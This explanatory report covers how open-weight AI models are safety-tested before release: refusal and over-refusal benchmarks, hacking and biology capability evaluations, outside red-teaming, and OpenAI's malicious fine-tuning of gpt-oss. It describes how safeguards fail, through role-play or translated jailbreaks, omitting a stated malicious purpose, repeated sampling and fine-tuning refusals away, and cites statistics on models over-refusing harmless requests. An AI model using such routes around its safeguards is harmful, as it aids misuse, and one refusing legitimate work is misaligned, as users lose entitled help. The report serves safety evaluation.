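# Safety Testing of Open-Weight AI Models Before Release, and Why It Cannot Cover Every Use

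## Open-weight models and the people who build on them

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters anyone can download and change. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large language model has billions of them. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the model using its weights and the code for its architecture. Well-known families include Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi, DeepSeek, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Many of these models work only with text, while others are multimodal, meaning they also handle images or sound.

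Many developers test a model before they publish its weights, checking for dangerous abilities and how reliably it refuses harmful requests. After publication, other people turn the model into customer-service assistants, coding tools, legal software and many other products that the developer doesn't know about. Developers expect this, and commonly tell the people who build on their models to test again for their own use. This raises the question of how much anyone can learn about a model before knowing how it will be used.

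### What a release contains

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires more than published weights for an AI system to count as open source, although people often use "open-weight" and "open-source" interchangeably. It also requires a data recipe, which is an account of what data went into the training and how the developer prepared it. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none included a data recipe. Its introduction does mention a fuller release, by a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and published the weights, the data and the training code.

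Someone who has only a model's weights can ask the model any question, inspect its internals and retrain it, but cannot look up what data it was trained on. If the model does well on a published test, an outsider has no sure way to tell whether the test questions were in that data.

Open weights also make some testing easier. Outside researchers can examine the same weights that businesses run, without asking permission and without a company changing them mid-experiment. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek R1, whose release let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier.

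### What people change

People who download a model often change it before they use it. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, such as a company's past support conversations, and it alters the weights. Quantisation stores the weights at lower numerical precision (for example, four bits per number instead of sixteen) so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Merging combines the weights of two or more models. Each produces a derivative model, which can behave differently from the original. Even fine-tuning on harmless examples can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

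Other changes do not alter the weights. A system prompt is a set of instructions about the model's role and limits that the deployer puts at the start of every conversation. Tools are programs that the model can call, such as a search engine, a customer database or a payment system, which let its output have effects outside the conversation. A guard model is a separate classifier that screens users' inputs or the main model's outputs.

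### From developer to user

The developer is the organisation that trains a model and publishes its weights. A downstream developer modifies the model or builds a product on it, and a deployer puts the finished product into use. The users at the end of this chain may not know which model they are talking to.

Harvey, which sells AI software to lawyers, is an example of how a company joins such a chain. Constantin (2026), in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights*, reports that the cost of AI models had pushed Harvey's gross margin from about 50% to minus 50% by June 2026. The margin turned positive after the company built its own model on Kimi K3. Here Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi K3, is the developer, Harvey is the downstream developer, and a law firm that gives the software to its staff is a deployer. In many companies, one team both adapts the model and runs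 the service.

The chain is often longer than that. Unsloth, a community account on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, takes other organisations' models and publishes quantised versions and versions ready for fine-tuning. Hugging Face's August 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, ranks Unsloth as the third-largest source of derivatives on the platform, after Qwen and Google. Many of Unsloth's builds are based on Alibaba's Qwen models. Anyone who fine-tunes one of those builds produces a model two steps removed from Alibaba's release.

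Hugging Face (2026), in its spring review of the platform, found that independent or unaffiliated developers accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. Many of them quantise, adapt and redistribute other people's models, and so decide much of what an ordinary user can run. Casper and colleagues point out that any participant in these long supply chains, which often cross national borders, can add harmful behaviour, including a backdoor (a hidden response triggered by a particular input). They also note that long supply chains make it harder to establish who is responsible when something goes wrong.

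### Two kinds of test

The two main kinds of safety test for a model are capability evaluations and safeguard evaluations. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, whether or not it should. The tester might give it hacking exercises, or ask it to find the fault in a failed laboratory procedure, and score the answers. A safeguard evaluation measures how reliably a model, or the system around it, declines or blocks harmful requests. Testers usually send it a list of such requests and measure the share it complies with, which is called the attack success rate.

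Suppose a model knows how to make a dangerous pathogen and always refuses to explain it. It would do perfectly in a safeguard evaluation, but a proper capability evaluation would find the knowledge. If the model stays on its owner's servers, the refusals give substantial protection, because users can reach the knowledge only by getting past them. Anyone who has the weights, however, can train the model to stop refusing. So for an open-weight release, a good safeguard result supports a much narrower conclusion, roughly that the published model refused the testers' requests in the set-up they used.

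### What a host can do and a publisher cannot

Instead of publishing a model's weights, a company can host the model. It keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, write that hosting lets the company monitor use after release, limit the rate of requests, look for unusual activity, investigate abuse, cut off a customer, update the safeguards and retire the model. The developer can do none of these things to a copy of the weights that someone has downloaded.

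Hosts commonly run classifiers that filter out harmful requests and answers. A developer can publish such a filter alongside its model's weights, and Casper and colleagues consider this valuable, but a user who runs the model at home can leave the filter off.

Two OpenAI releases show why a faulty model is harder to withdraw once its weights are public. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. After the release, outside evaluators found that the new version was excessively sycophantic (it flattered users and agreed with them too readily) and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version, and users did not have to do anything because the weights were on the company's own servers. Later that year, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month by the time Casper and colleagues wrote. If that model had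 had the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, urged people to switch, and made the original harder to get by taking it off its download page. But there is no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

The GPT-4o fault got past whatever checks OpenAI ran before the update, and the company fixed it afterwards. It could do so because it hosts the model. For an open-weight developer, the tests before publication are the last ones that can change what everybody receives, so more depends on them than on the same tests of a hosted model. Casper and colleagues suggest staged deployment as a partial remedy. The developer first offers limited access, watches for unexpected uses, and adjusts the safeguards or the release plan before releasing the weights.

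The developer also cannot see what people do with the model. A host can check who its customers are and read its logs for signs of misuse. It can also draw on those logs for the next round of tests, since they contain what people really ask. An open-weight developer has no such record for copies on other people's machines. Toh and Jain describe a single tested model, A, from which other people produce derivatives A₁ to Aₙ by fine-tuning, merging, quantising, or wrapping the model in an agent with tools. They then re-upload the derivatives for others to change again. Nothing obliges anyone to test a derivative before using it, and no information flows back to the developer. Toh and Jain conclude that developers should not publish the weights of the most capable systems at all. Unlike their description of the lost controls, that conclusion depends on how one values the benefits of openness,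 which they list as private local use, independent auditing, adaptation to neglected languages, and less dependence on a few suppliers.

A business that runs an open-weight model on its own or rented servers still has some control. It can filter, log and replace the model within its own product just as a host can, although nobody can do this for every copy. Unlike a host's customers, the business can also keep its model the same. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, people who relied on it got a different model. A company with its own copy can test that copy and keep relying on the result for as long as it leaves the model, and everything around it, unchanged.

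### How widely people build on open weights

Most of the published figures on open-weight models come from Hugging Face. The platform now hosts more than 3 million public models, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of its autumn report. Users added about 2 million repositories (models, datasets and small applications) in the first ten months of 2026. In September, software that identified itself as an AI agent created roughly one in seven new repositories.

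Qwen alone has more than 170,000 derivatives by this count, up from about 113,000 in March. In August, Alibaba gave a higher figure of more than 300,000, as Rai (2026) reports in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. The counts differ partly because they include different models. Hugging Face's spring review, for example, counted over 200,000 instead of 113,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag.

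Download figures need even more care. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks open language models from the main producing regions, counted 2.04 billion total downloads by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. Rai's article credits Alibaba's models alone with more than 3 billion in six months. These two figures cannot be measuring the same thing, and neither measures use. Automated systems inflate the count by repeatedly downloading the same small models, while a single download can serve every customer of a large website.

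Downloads are concentrated in a small share of models. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, another Chinese summary of Hugging Face data, states that 85.6% of the models on the platform have had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime, and that 1.5% of the repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads. Even testing only that 1.5% would mean covering about 44,000 repositories, since the platform held 2.96 million at the time of the count. The count also leaves out any derivative that a company makes for itself and never uploads.

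Price explains a good part of the demand. According to 凤凰网's summary, the leading open models match the scores of the best closed ones two to five months later, and in some uses cost about a tenth as much. In Mozilla's 2026 survey of developers, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. Asked about obstacles to using open models, 18% named the difficulty of evaluating or comparing them, fewer than named computing costs (27%) or security, privacy and compliance (26%). That is still a sizeable group having trouble with the evaluation that model developers ask them to do.

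In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives published an investigation of American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees attributed the trend to the models being cheap, easy to customise and effective. Their examples were the rental platform Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Between them, the three companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Bot Mutiny's blog post *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on US providers' servers, and that one assistant handles roughly 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day.

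The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and China Select Committee (2026) note in their foreword that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without saying where it came from. They are concerned with Chinese models, whose spread they compare to that of Huawei's network equipment, and they want those models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. But weights from any country can be reused in the same way. The committees found much of the use hard to track and recommended, among other measures, an AI bill of materials, which lists the components inside an AI product. Alibaba's sales records could not have filled the gap, because neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one, according to Bot Mutiny.

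## What tests of the released model can show

On 15 July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab published the weights of Inkling, a model that takes text, images and sound as input and answers in text. A smaller version, Inkling-Small, followed two weeks later. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company tested both models. The tests included most of what a careful developer does before a release: sending the model harmful requests, checking that it still answers harmless ones, measuring dangerous abilities, and inviting outside experts to look for failures. Each method supports a different conclusion, usually a narrower one than readers might draw from the score.

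### Refusal benchmarks

A refusal benchmark is a safeguard evaluation that gives a model a fixed list of harmful requests. A scorer, usually another language model, judges the responses. Inkling's results include the StrongREJECT benchmark, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. A jailbreak is a way of wording or disguising a request so that a model answers what it would otherwise refuse.

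StrongREJECT has 313 questions in six categories, among them violence, disinformation and illegal goods. The scorer notes whether the model refused, then rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing the answer is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score for one answer is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, so a refusal scores 0. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.63. A vague or incoherent answer scores close to 0 even if the model did not refuse.

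Souly and colleagues wanted a formula like this because many earlier studies had counted every answer without a refusal as a successful attack. To check it, they had five people rate how harmful 1,361 answers were. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overstated the harm by 0.48 on average, while StrongREJECT's scoring overstated it by 0.01.

If a model gives a detailed, harmful answer to one of the 313 questions, and a person reads the answer and confirms it, the test has shown that the model can behave this way. If the model is open-weight, every unmodified copy can too, because they all have the same weights. If the model refuses all 313 questions, the tester has learned only that it refused them in that wording, with those settings, on those attempts, and another wording might still get an answer.

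The industry consortium MLCommons lists the limits of its test in *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*. The test covers only the hazards named in its standard, and it uses artificial single prompts instead of sustained conversations. Its results are also substantially uncertain, partly because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

That last source of uncertainty can be large. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an older open-weight model, without any jailbreak. In the ordinary run, their StrongREJECT-style scorer counted no harmful answers. When they generated 100 answers to each request, using the default randomness setting of a popular program for running models at home, the scorer found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, though some answers were incoherent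 or off topic. If a model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer each time, someone who asks 90 times has about a 60% chance of getting at least one.

Tests can also record failures that did not happen. For jailbreaks that translate the request into a less common language, Nguyen and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 96.0% when they searched for refusal phrases and 2.7% with the StrongREJECT-style scorer. They read 50 of the supposedly successful answers from one model, and in 31 the model had only translated the request back into English. An attack success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows how the tester counted successes and how many tries each request got.

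The choice of questions also matters. Souly and colleagues wanted to measure how well jailbreaks work, so they kept only questions that the leading models of the time refused when asked without one. They also kept only questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so that publishing model answers would not spread dangerous information. A current model that answers many of these questions without a jailbreak is doing worse than the leading models of 2024. Refusing nearly all of them is unremarkable, and it does not show how the model would treat a request for information that is hard to find.

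### Harmless requests that look harmful

A model that refused everything would get full marks on a refusal benchmark. To catch this, testers add harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, and measure the share that the model answers. Refusing these requests is a failure called over-refusal, which suggests that the model is reacting to alarming words rather than to what the person wants.

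*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of the older tests. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, written by hand, and OR-Bench has 80,000. Among the 32 models tested on OR-Bench, those with more safety training tended to refuse harmless requests more often.

RefusalBench has 141 biology prompts in groups of three, each group setting the same protein-design task for three different targets: an ordinary human protein, one from a dangerous germ, and one from a toxin or an organism under special US controls. The 19 models tested refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the prompts. Weidener and colleagues work at a company that builds AI for science, where one refusal can halt a whole automated pipeline, so they have reason to be concerned about over-refusal. But their data also show that a higher refusal rate does not necessarily mean better judgement. Grok 4.20 scored highest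 on Youden's J, the rate of right refusals minus the rate of wrong ones, although it ranked only seventh by how much it refused. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower on this measure than earlier versions and was no better at spotting the riskiest targets.

Other benchmarks match each harmful prompt with a harmless one. FORTRESS, which Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) built at the data company Scale AI, is the most relevant here because Inkling's results include it. Its public part has 500 expert-written prompts on weapons of mass destruction and explosives, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial activity. *ROK-FORTRESS*, a Korean-English extension by Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), explains that the harmful prompt in each pair uses tactics such as role-play, disguised text or an emotional appeal, while the harmless one shares its keywords but has a plainly innocent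 purpose. A well-adjusted model refuses the harmful prompt and answers the harmless one.

For FORTRESS, Knight and colleagues wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions for each harmful prompt, which an automated judge uses to score how harmful the answer is. A model that reveals one detail therefore scores better than a model that supplies a plan. The questions also affect what counts as harm. An original FORTRESS score can partly reflect whether the model added a disclaimer, because the scoring penalises omissions such as a missing safety warning. Lee and colleagues removed this penalty in their version.

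### How the choice of test decides the verdict

Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports scores for nine models on StrongREJECT and both halves of FORTRESS. Higher is better on all three. The benign column shows scores on FORTRESS's harmless partner prompts.

| Model | Weights | StrongREJECT | FORTRESS adversarial | FORTRESS benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | open | 98.6% | 78.0% | 95.9% |
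| Nemotron 3 Ultra | open | 98.7% | 77.6% | 90.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | open | 99.5% | 54.1% | 98.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | open | 99.8% | 65.6% | 97.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | open | 98.5% | 71.3% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open | 98.6% | 36.0% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | closed | 98.0% | 65.2% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | closed | 98.7% | 96.0% | 55.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | 98.5% | 82.4% | 98.1% |

Inkling and DeepSeek V4 Pro have the same StrongREJECT score but are 42 points apart on FORTRESS's adversarial prompts. If DeepSeek had published only its StrongREJECT score, a reader could reasonably have concluded from that accurate figure that its model was as safe as Inkling. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reports a similar gap for the smaller DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scored 97.4% on StrongREJECT and 32.0% on the adversarial prompts.

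Less than two points separate the best and worst of these models on StrongREJECT, so it is hardly useful for ranking them. Kimi K2.6 comes first on it but sixth of nine on the adversarial prompts. This is roughly what one would expect if nearly all developers now train their models to refuse plainly harmful questions, but differ in how well that training works when the request is disguised or framed as role-play.

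Claude Fable 5 is far ahead on the adversarial prompts, but it scores only 55.1% on the benign ones. A company that answers the public's questions on any subject might accept that, but one that sells software to toxicologists probably could not, and might do better with a model that looks less safe on the adversarial prompts.

Averages can hide the same problem. Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard combines five tests into one score. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), DeepSeek R1 averaged 0.87 out of 1, with 0.98 on SimpleSafetyTests and 0.47 on HarmBench. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, HELM sends HarmBench's requests directly, whereas the original version adds 16 kinds of jailbreak attack to them, so jailbreaks don't explain the low score.

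Some testers withhold some or all of their test questions to keep them out of models' training data. Scale AI has released 500 of its more than 1,010 FORTRESS prompts. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, keeps all the items in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* private. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the withheld questions are any good.

### Tests of dangerous abilities

Thinking Machines Lab's capability evaluations tested both Inkling's knowledge of weapons and hacking and its ability to apply that knowledge in realistic settings. Practical tasks take longer and cost more to run than quizzes, but they give better evidence of what a person could do with the model.

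A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it has a dangerous ability. Failure is less conclusive, because the model may lack the ability or the tester may have given it a poor prompt, unsuitable tools or too little time. Testers use the term "elicitation" for bringing out a model's full ability, and weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is.

Two assessments from the summer of 2026 show what government testers can establish. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested the hacking abilities of Kimi K3. Moonshot AI had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The agencies issued their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

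One test was ExploitBench, a set of 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model is given a vulnerable copy of V8 and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of the 24% that the agencies give for GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model for hacking in June. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, while the best models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

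The agencies also used a simulated company network called The Last Ones. It has about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one run, although on average it reached step 17. From that run, the agencies concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if somebody directs it to and gives it initial access to the network. They also explain that the result is limited because nobody was defending the simulated network, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately built in a route to the end. The test therefore does not establish that Kimi K3 could get through a well-defended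 network.

The agencies call the whole assessment preliminary. Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, they could run only a selection of tests. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability depends on ExploitBench alone, so the margin of error is wider than for other models. The closed US models in the comparison ran with their hosted safeguards switched off to show their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in these tests.

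Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June, CAISI finished assessing the model on 8 July, and the results came out on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). By then, the weights had been public for a month. The results could help people decide how to use the model, but they came too late to help Z.ai decide whether to release it.

One advantage of testing late was that CAISI could run the released model as a business might. According to the full report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers. It used a quantised version because Z.ai appeared to serve that one to its own users, and it repeated two of Z.ai's published benchmarks to check its set-up.

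The report also shows how set-up can affect scores. CAISI ran the mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. The two government documents differ slightly on GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score. CAISI's report gives 21.4%, with an error of 0.9, while the joint assessment two weeks later gives 24%. The difference is small compared with the 57.2% scored by Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the report, but it is a reason not to read much into gaps of two or three points between models.

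CAISI sent GLM-5.2 30 requests for help with hacking, each with an explicitly malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them. It kept refusing most of them even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve the same sort of work without a stated malicious purpose, it refused none. The refusals seem to depend on the stated purpose, which an attacker can leave out. Testing with only the 30 requests would have made the model's safeguards look much stronger.

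In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test but much more often, and in more detail, than the US ones. CAISI measured whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, not whether the details were correct. A high score is evidence that the model is willing to answer, but a separate capability test is needed to find out whether the answers would help anyone.

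*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that evaluators should ask what risk a model adds to the tools an attacker already has, known as its marginal risk. To estimate this, evaluators have to name the attacker, identify the obstacle in that person's way, and work out whether the model removes it. Knowing that a model has a dangerous ability, or how it scores on a benchmark, is therefore not enough to determine whether releasing it makes matters worse.

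### Red-teamers and outside testers

In red-teaming, people try to make the model misbehave by any means they can think of, instead of working through a fixed list. They can hold long conversations, switch tactics when one fails, and follow up anything odd. Red-teaming is therefore good for finding failures nobody had thought of, but poor for measuring how common they are, because the result depends on who was looking and for how long.

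Thinking Machines Lab used it alongside three tracks of internal tests. The first covered hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The second covered general misuse, both through direct requests for harmful content and in settings where the model can operate tools. The third paired harmful prompts with similar but harmless ones across text, images and sound, in 17 languages. Multimodal models need tests like these because a model may refuse a typed question but answer it when it is spoken or appears in a picture. The company describes the results of all three tracks as in line with those of other open-weight models.

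Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling, and each had its own remit:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse that broke the company's rules for the model.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, covering suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI tried to bring out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
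- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could tell it was being tested.

None of them found an ability that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allow, and none that examined safeguards found Inkling's meaningfully weaker. The company also fine-tuned the model to comply with harmful requests and reached a similar conclusion.

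Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges in the model card that Inkling still sometimes complies with role-play and indirectly worded requests about harmful subjects. This is consistent with its scores, since Inkling does 20 points worse on FORTRESS's adversarial prompts, which use such tactics, than on StrongREJECT. The company says any open-weight model has this problem, and advises people who build on Inkling to add a guard model such as Llama Guard rather than rely on its refusals alone.

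The overall finding, that release was unlikely to add material risk, is relative to models that people could already download. That comparison is a reasonable basis for deciding about one release, because those models would have remained available even if Inkling had been withheld. It does not show that Inkling is safe in absolute terms, and the standard changes whenever somebody publishes a more dangerous model. Thinking Machines Lab itself says that not advancing the frontier of dangerous abilities is important but not sufficient. It says it also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, its accessibility or the ease of customising it would make harmful abilities easier to use.

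Outside testers have less of a stake in a good result than the developer, but they depend on the developer for access. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes the terms of access to one closed Anthropic model. The UK AISI received an early snapshot, and the outside groups gave their first findings to Anthropic, which compared them with its own results on the snapshots and the final version. Strictly, a test of a snapshot is evidence only about that snapshot, so outsiders have to trust the developer of a closed model about what changed afterwards. If the weights are published, anyone can repeat the test on them.

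When red-teamers find no way to break a model, their report is more useful if it states how much effort they made. FAR.AI does this in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which covers four hosted models. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information in every subject tested. The testers found no such universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and they estimate that finding one by the same method would probably cost more than $14,000. "That is not a certificate of safety," they write of the two stronger models, which had withstood only the attacks tested. But the cost estimate gives readers some idea of who could afford to break a model, which they could not learn from a pass result alone.

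### Refusals by the model and blocks by the host

When a closed model's service refuses a request, the refusal may have come from the host's filters instead of the model, and the two can look the same from the outside.

In biology tests of Anthropic's models, Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of strict refusals carried the same reason code. They take this as evidence that the refusals came from the service through which users reach the models, not from the weights. If so, a ranking of those models by refusal rate would reflect Anthropic's service rather than the models themselves.

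Hosted safety filters complicate any comparison between closed and open models. In *Toward a safer future* (2026), the article that launched its Safety Index on 1 December, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis says it tests closed models through their developers' own services. It runs open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers, to copy what a motivated attacker would do. The closed models' results therefore include the effect of their hosts' filters, while the open models' results reflect only the training of the weights. CAISI made the same choice when it tested GLM-5.2's safeguards, leaving the hosted filters on for the US models and adding none to the Chinese ones.

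This comparison is the right one for estimating how easily a member of the public could misuse each model. It is less suitable for judging which developer trained its model better, and it underrates the safety of an open-weight model in a product whose owner has added good filters. A test can also overrate safety if a developer runs it through its own hosted service with the filters on, because the score will include protection that the downloaded model lacks. CAISI warns that tests through Z.ai's or another company's service might give different results from its own, especially for safeguards.

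The index combines five tests, including versions of FORTRESS and OR-Bench and a new set of adversarial prompts. Its score averages how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals. Artificial Analysis limited this first version to harms that almost everyone condemns. It left out bias, manipulation and data privacy, where the right answer depends on judgement or context. These are everyday concerns for a company using a model to screen job applicants or handle medical records, but a high score on the index is no evidence of how well the model handles them.

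Even a test of bare weights covers only the version the developer published. CAISI describes its safeguard results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because its testers tried only prompting and did not remove the model's refusals.

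## Testing what the model could become after release

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train away its refusals. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Tests of the published version can therefore miss how dangerous a modified version would be.

Removing a model's refusals only exposes abilities it already has. An attacker can also train the model to improve at skills such as virology or hacking. Other people may add dangerous abilities by accident, since much of what helps a model with ordinary biology or security work would also help with an attack.

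In a worst-case fine-tuning test, the developer trains the model this way before release and then evaluates its capabilities. If a developer with better tools and more money than a likely attacker cannot make the model dangerous, the attacker probably can't either.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before publishing its weights in August 2025, using a method the researchers called malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars. This attacker could train gpt-oss a good deal further but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

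One person could do the training and another could cause the harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on severe risks, rates a model's biological capability as High if the model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. A novice could not do the training in this study, but could download the trained model if someone else uploaded it.

Developers often leave such assumptions unstated. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes that they specify six things about the attacker before testing: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. OpenAI's description covers skill and money fairly well but does not specify how long the attacker would keep trying.

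Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It fine-tuned gpt-oss for biology and for cybersecurity. It left out self-improvement because the model was not close to the framework's High capability level there, and a little more training seemed unlikely to change that.

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general ability. The researchers then produced one version for biology and another for hacking using reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked.

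The researchers compared the biology version with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals to give an upper estimate of what an attacker could get from it by jailbreaking. The table shows the biology version's results, and some of the expert scores come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

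| Test | Against human experts | Against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge (multiple-choice questions on things learned mainly by experience) | Above the 80th-percentile expert (63%), below the experts' consensus answers (80%) | About one point apart | Level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (finding the error in a published laboratory procedure) | Below (54%) | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
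| Gryphon Free Response (long answers about creating biological threats) | Above (about 20%) | Below | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench (finding errors in unpublished procedures) | Below (36.4%) | Below | Clearly above all three |

The Gryphon test is the clearest example of what testing only the released model would have missed. The released gpt-oss scored 0% because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version outscored the experts.

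On tacit knowledge, Wallace and colleagues scored the fine-tuned model one point above o3, but o3 scores higher in the model card. Zhang puts o3 ahead by 1.2 points. The paper's tests used a near-final version of gpt-oss and the card's used the released version, which may explain the difference. A gap of about one point is too small to show which model is better.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and roughly 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include them.

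Fine-tuning improved the model's hacking ability much less. On professional-level security puzzles, the version trained for hacking scored three points below o3, and its gain over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. In five simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless the testers gave it hints. Wallace and colleagues think this is partly because gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing its refusals could not help. Many of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

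OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either area, even after this training. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capability already available but would not significantly advance the frontier. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

### Which way the comparison is biased

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for biology but did not fine-tune the three open competitors it tested. In most of the comparisons, gpt-oss was also the only model with a web browser.

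Suppose the fine-tuned gpt-oss scores 60 on some test and a competitor scores 55 as published. If similar training would raise the competitor to 62, a determined attacker could already have got more from the competitor, even though the comparison shows gpt-oss five points ahead. OpenAI's method therefore tends to exaggerate what gpt-oss adds. This makes its finding of a small increase more believable, provided that OpenAI got reasonably close to gpt-oss's own limit. In general:

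error in the measured lead = ability missed in the competitor − ability missed in gpt-oss

The comparison probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead, since nobody fine-tuned the competitors. But OpenAI may also have missed some of gpt-oss's ability. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small, their tools were simple, and they did not try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

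The bias is reassuring only about the difference between the models. If the study underestimated DeepSeek R1-0528 or Kimi K2, attackers could already download a model more dangerous than its scores indicated.

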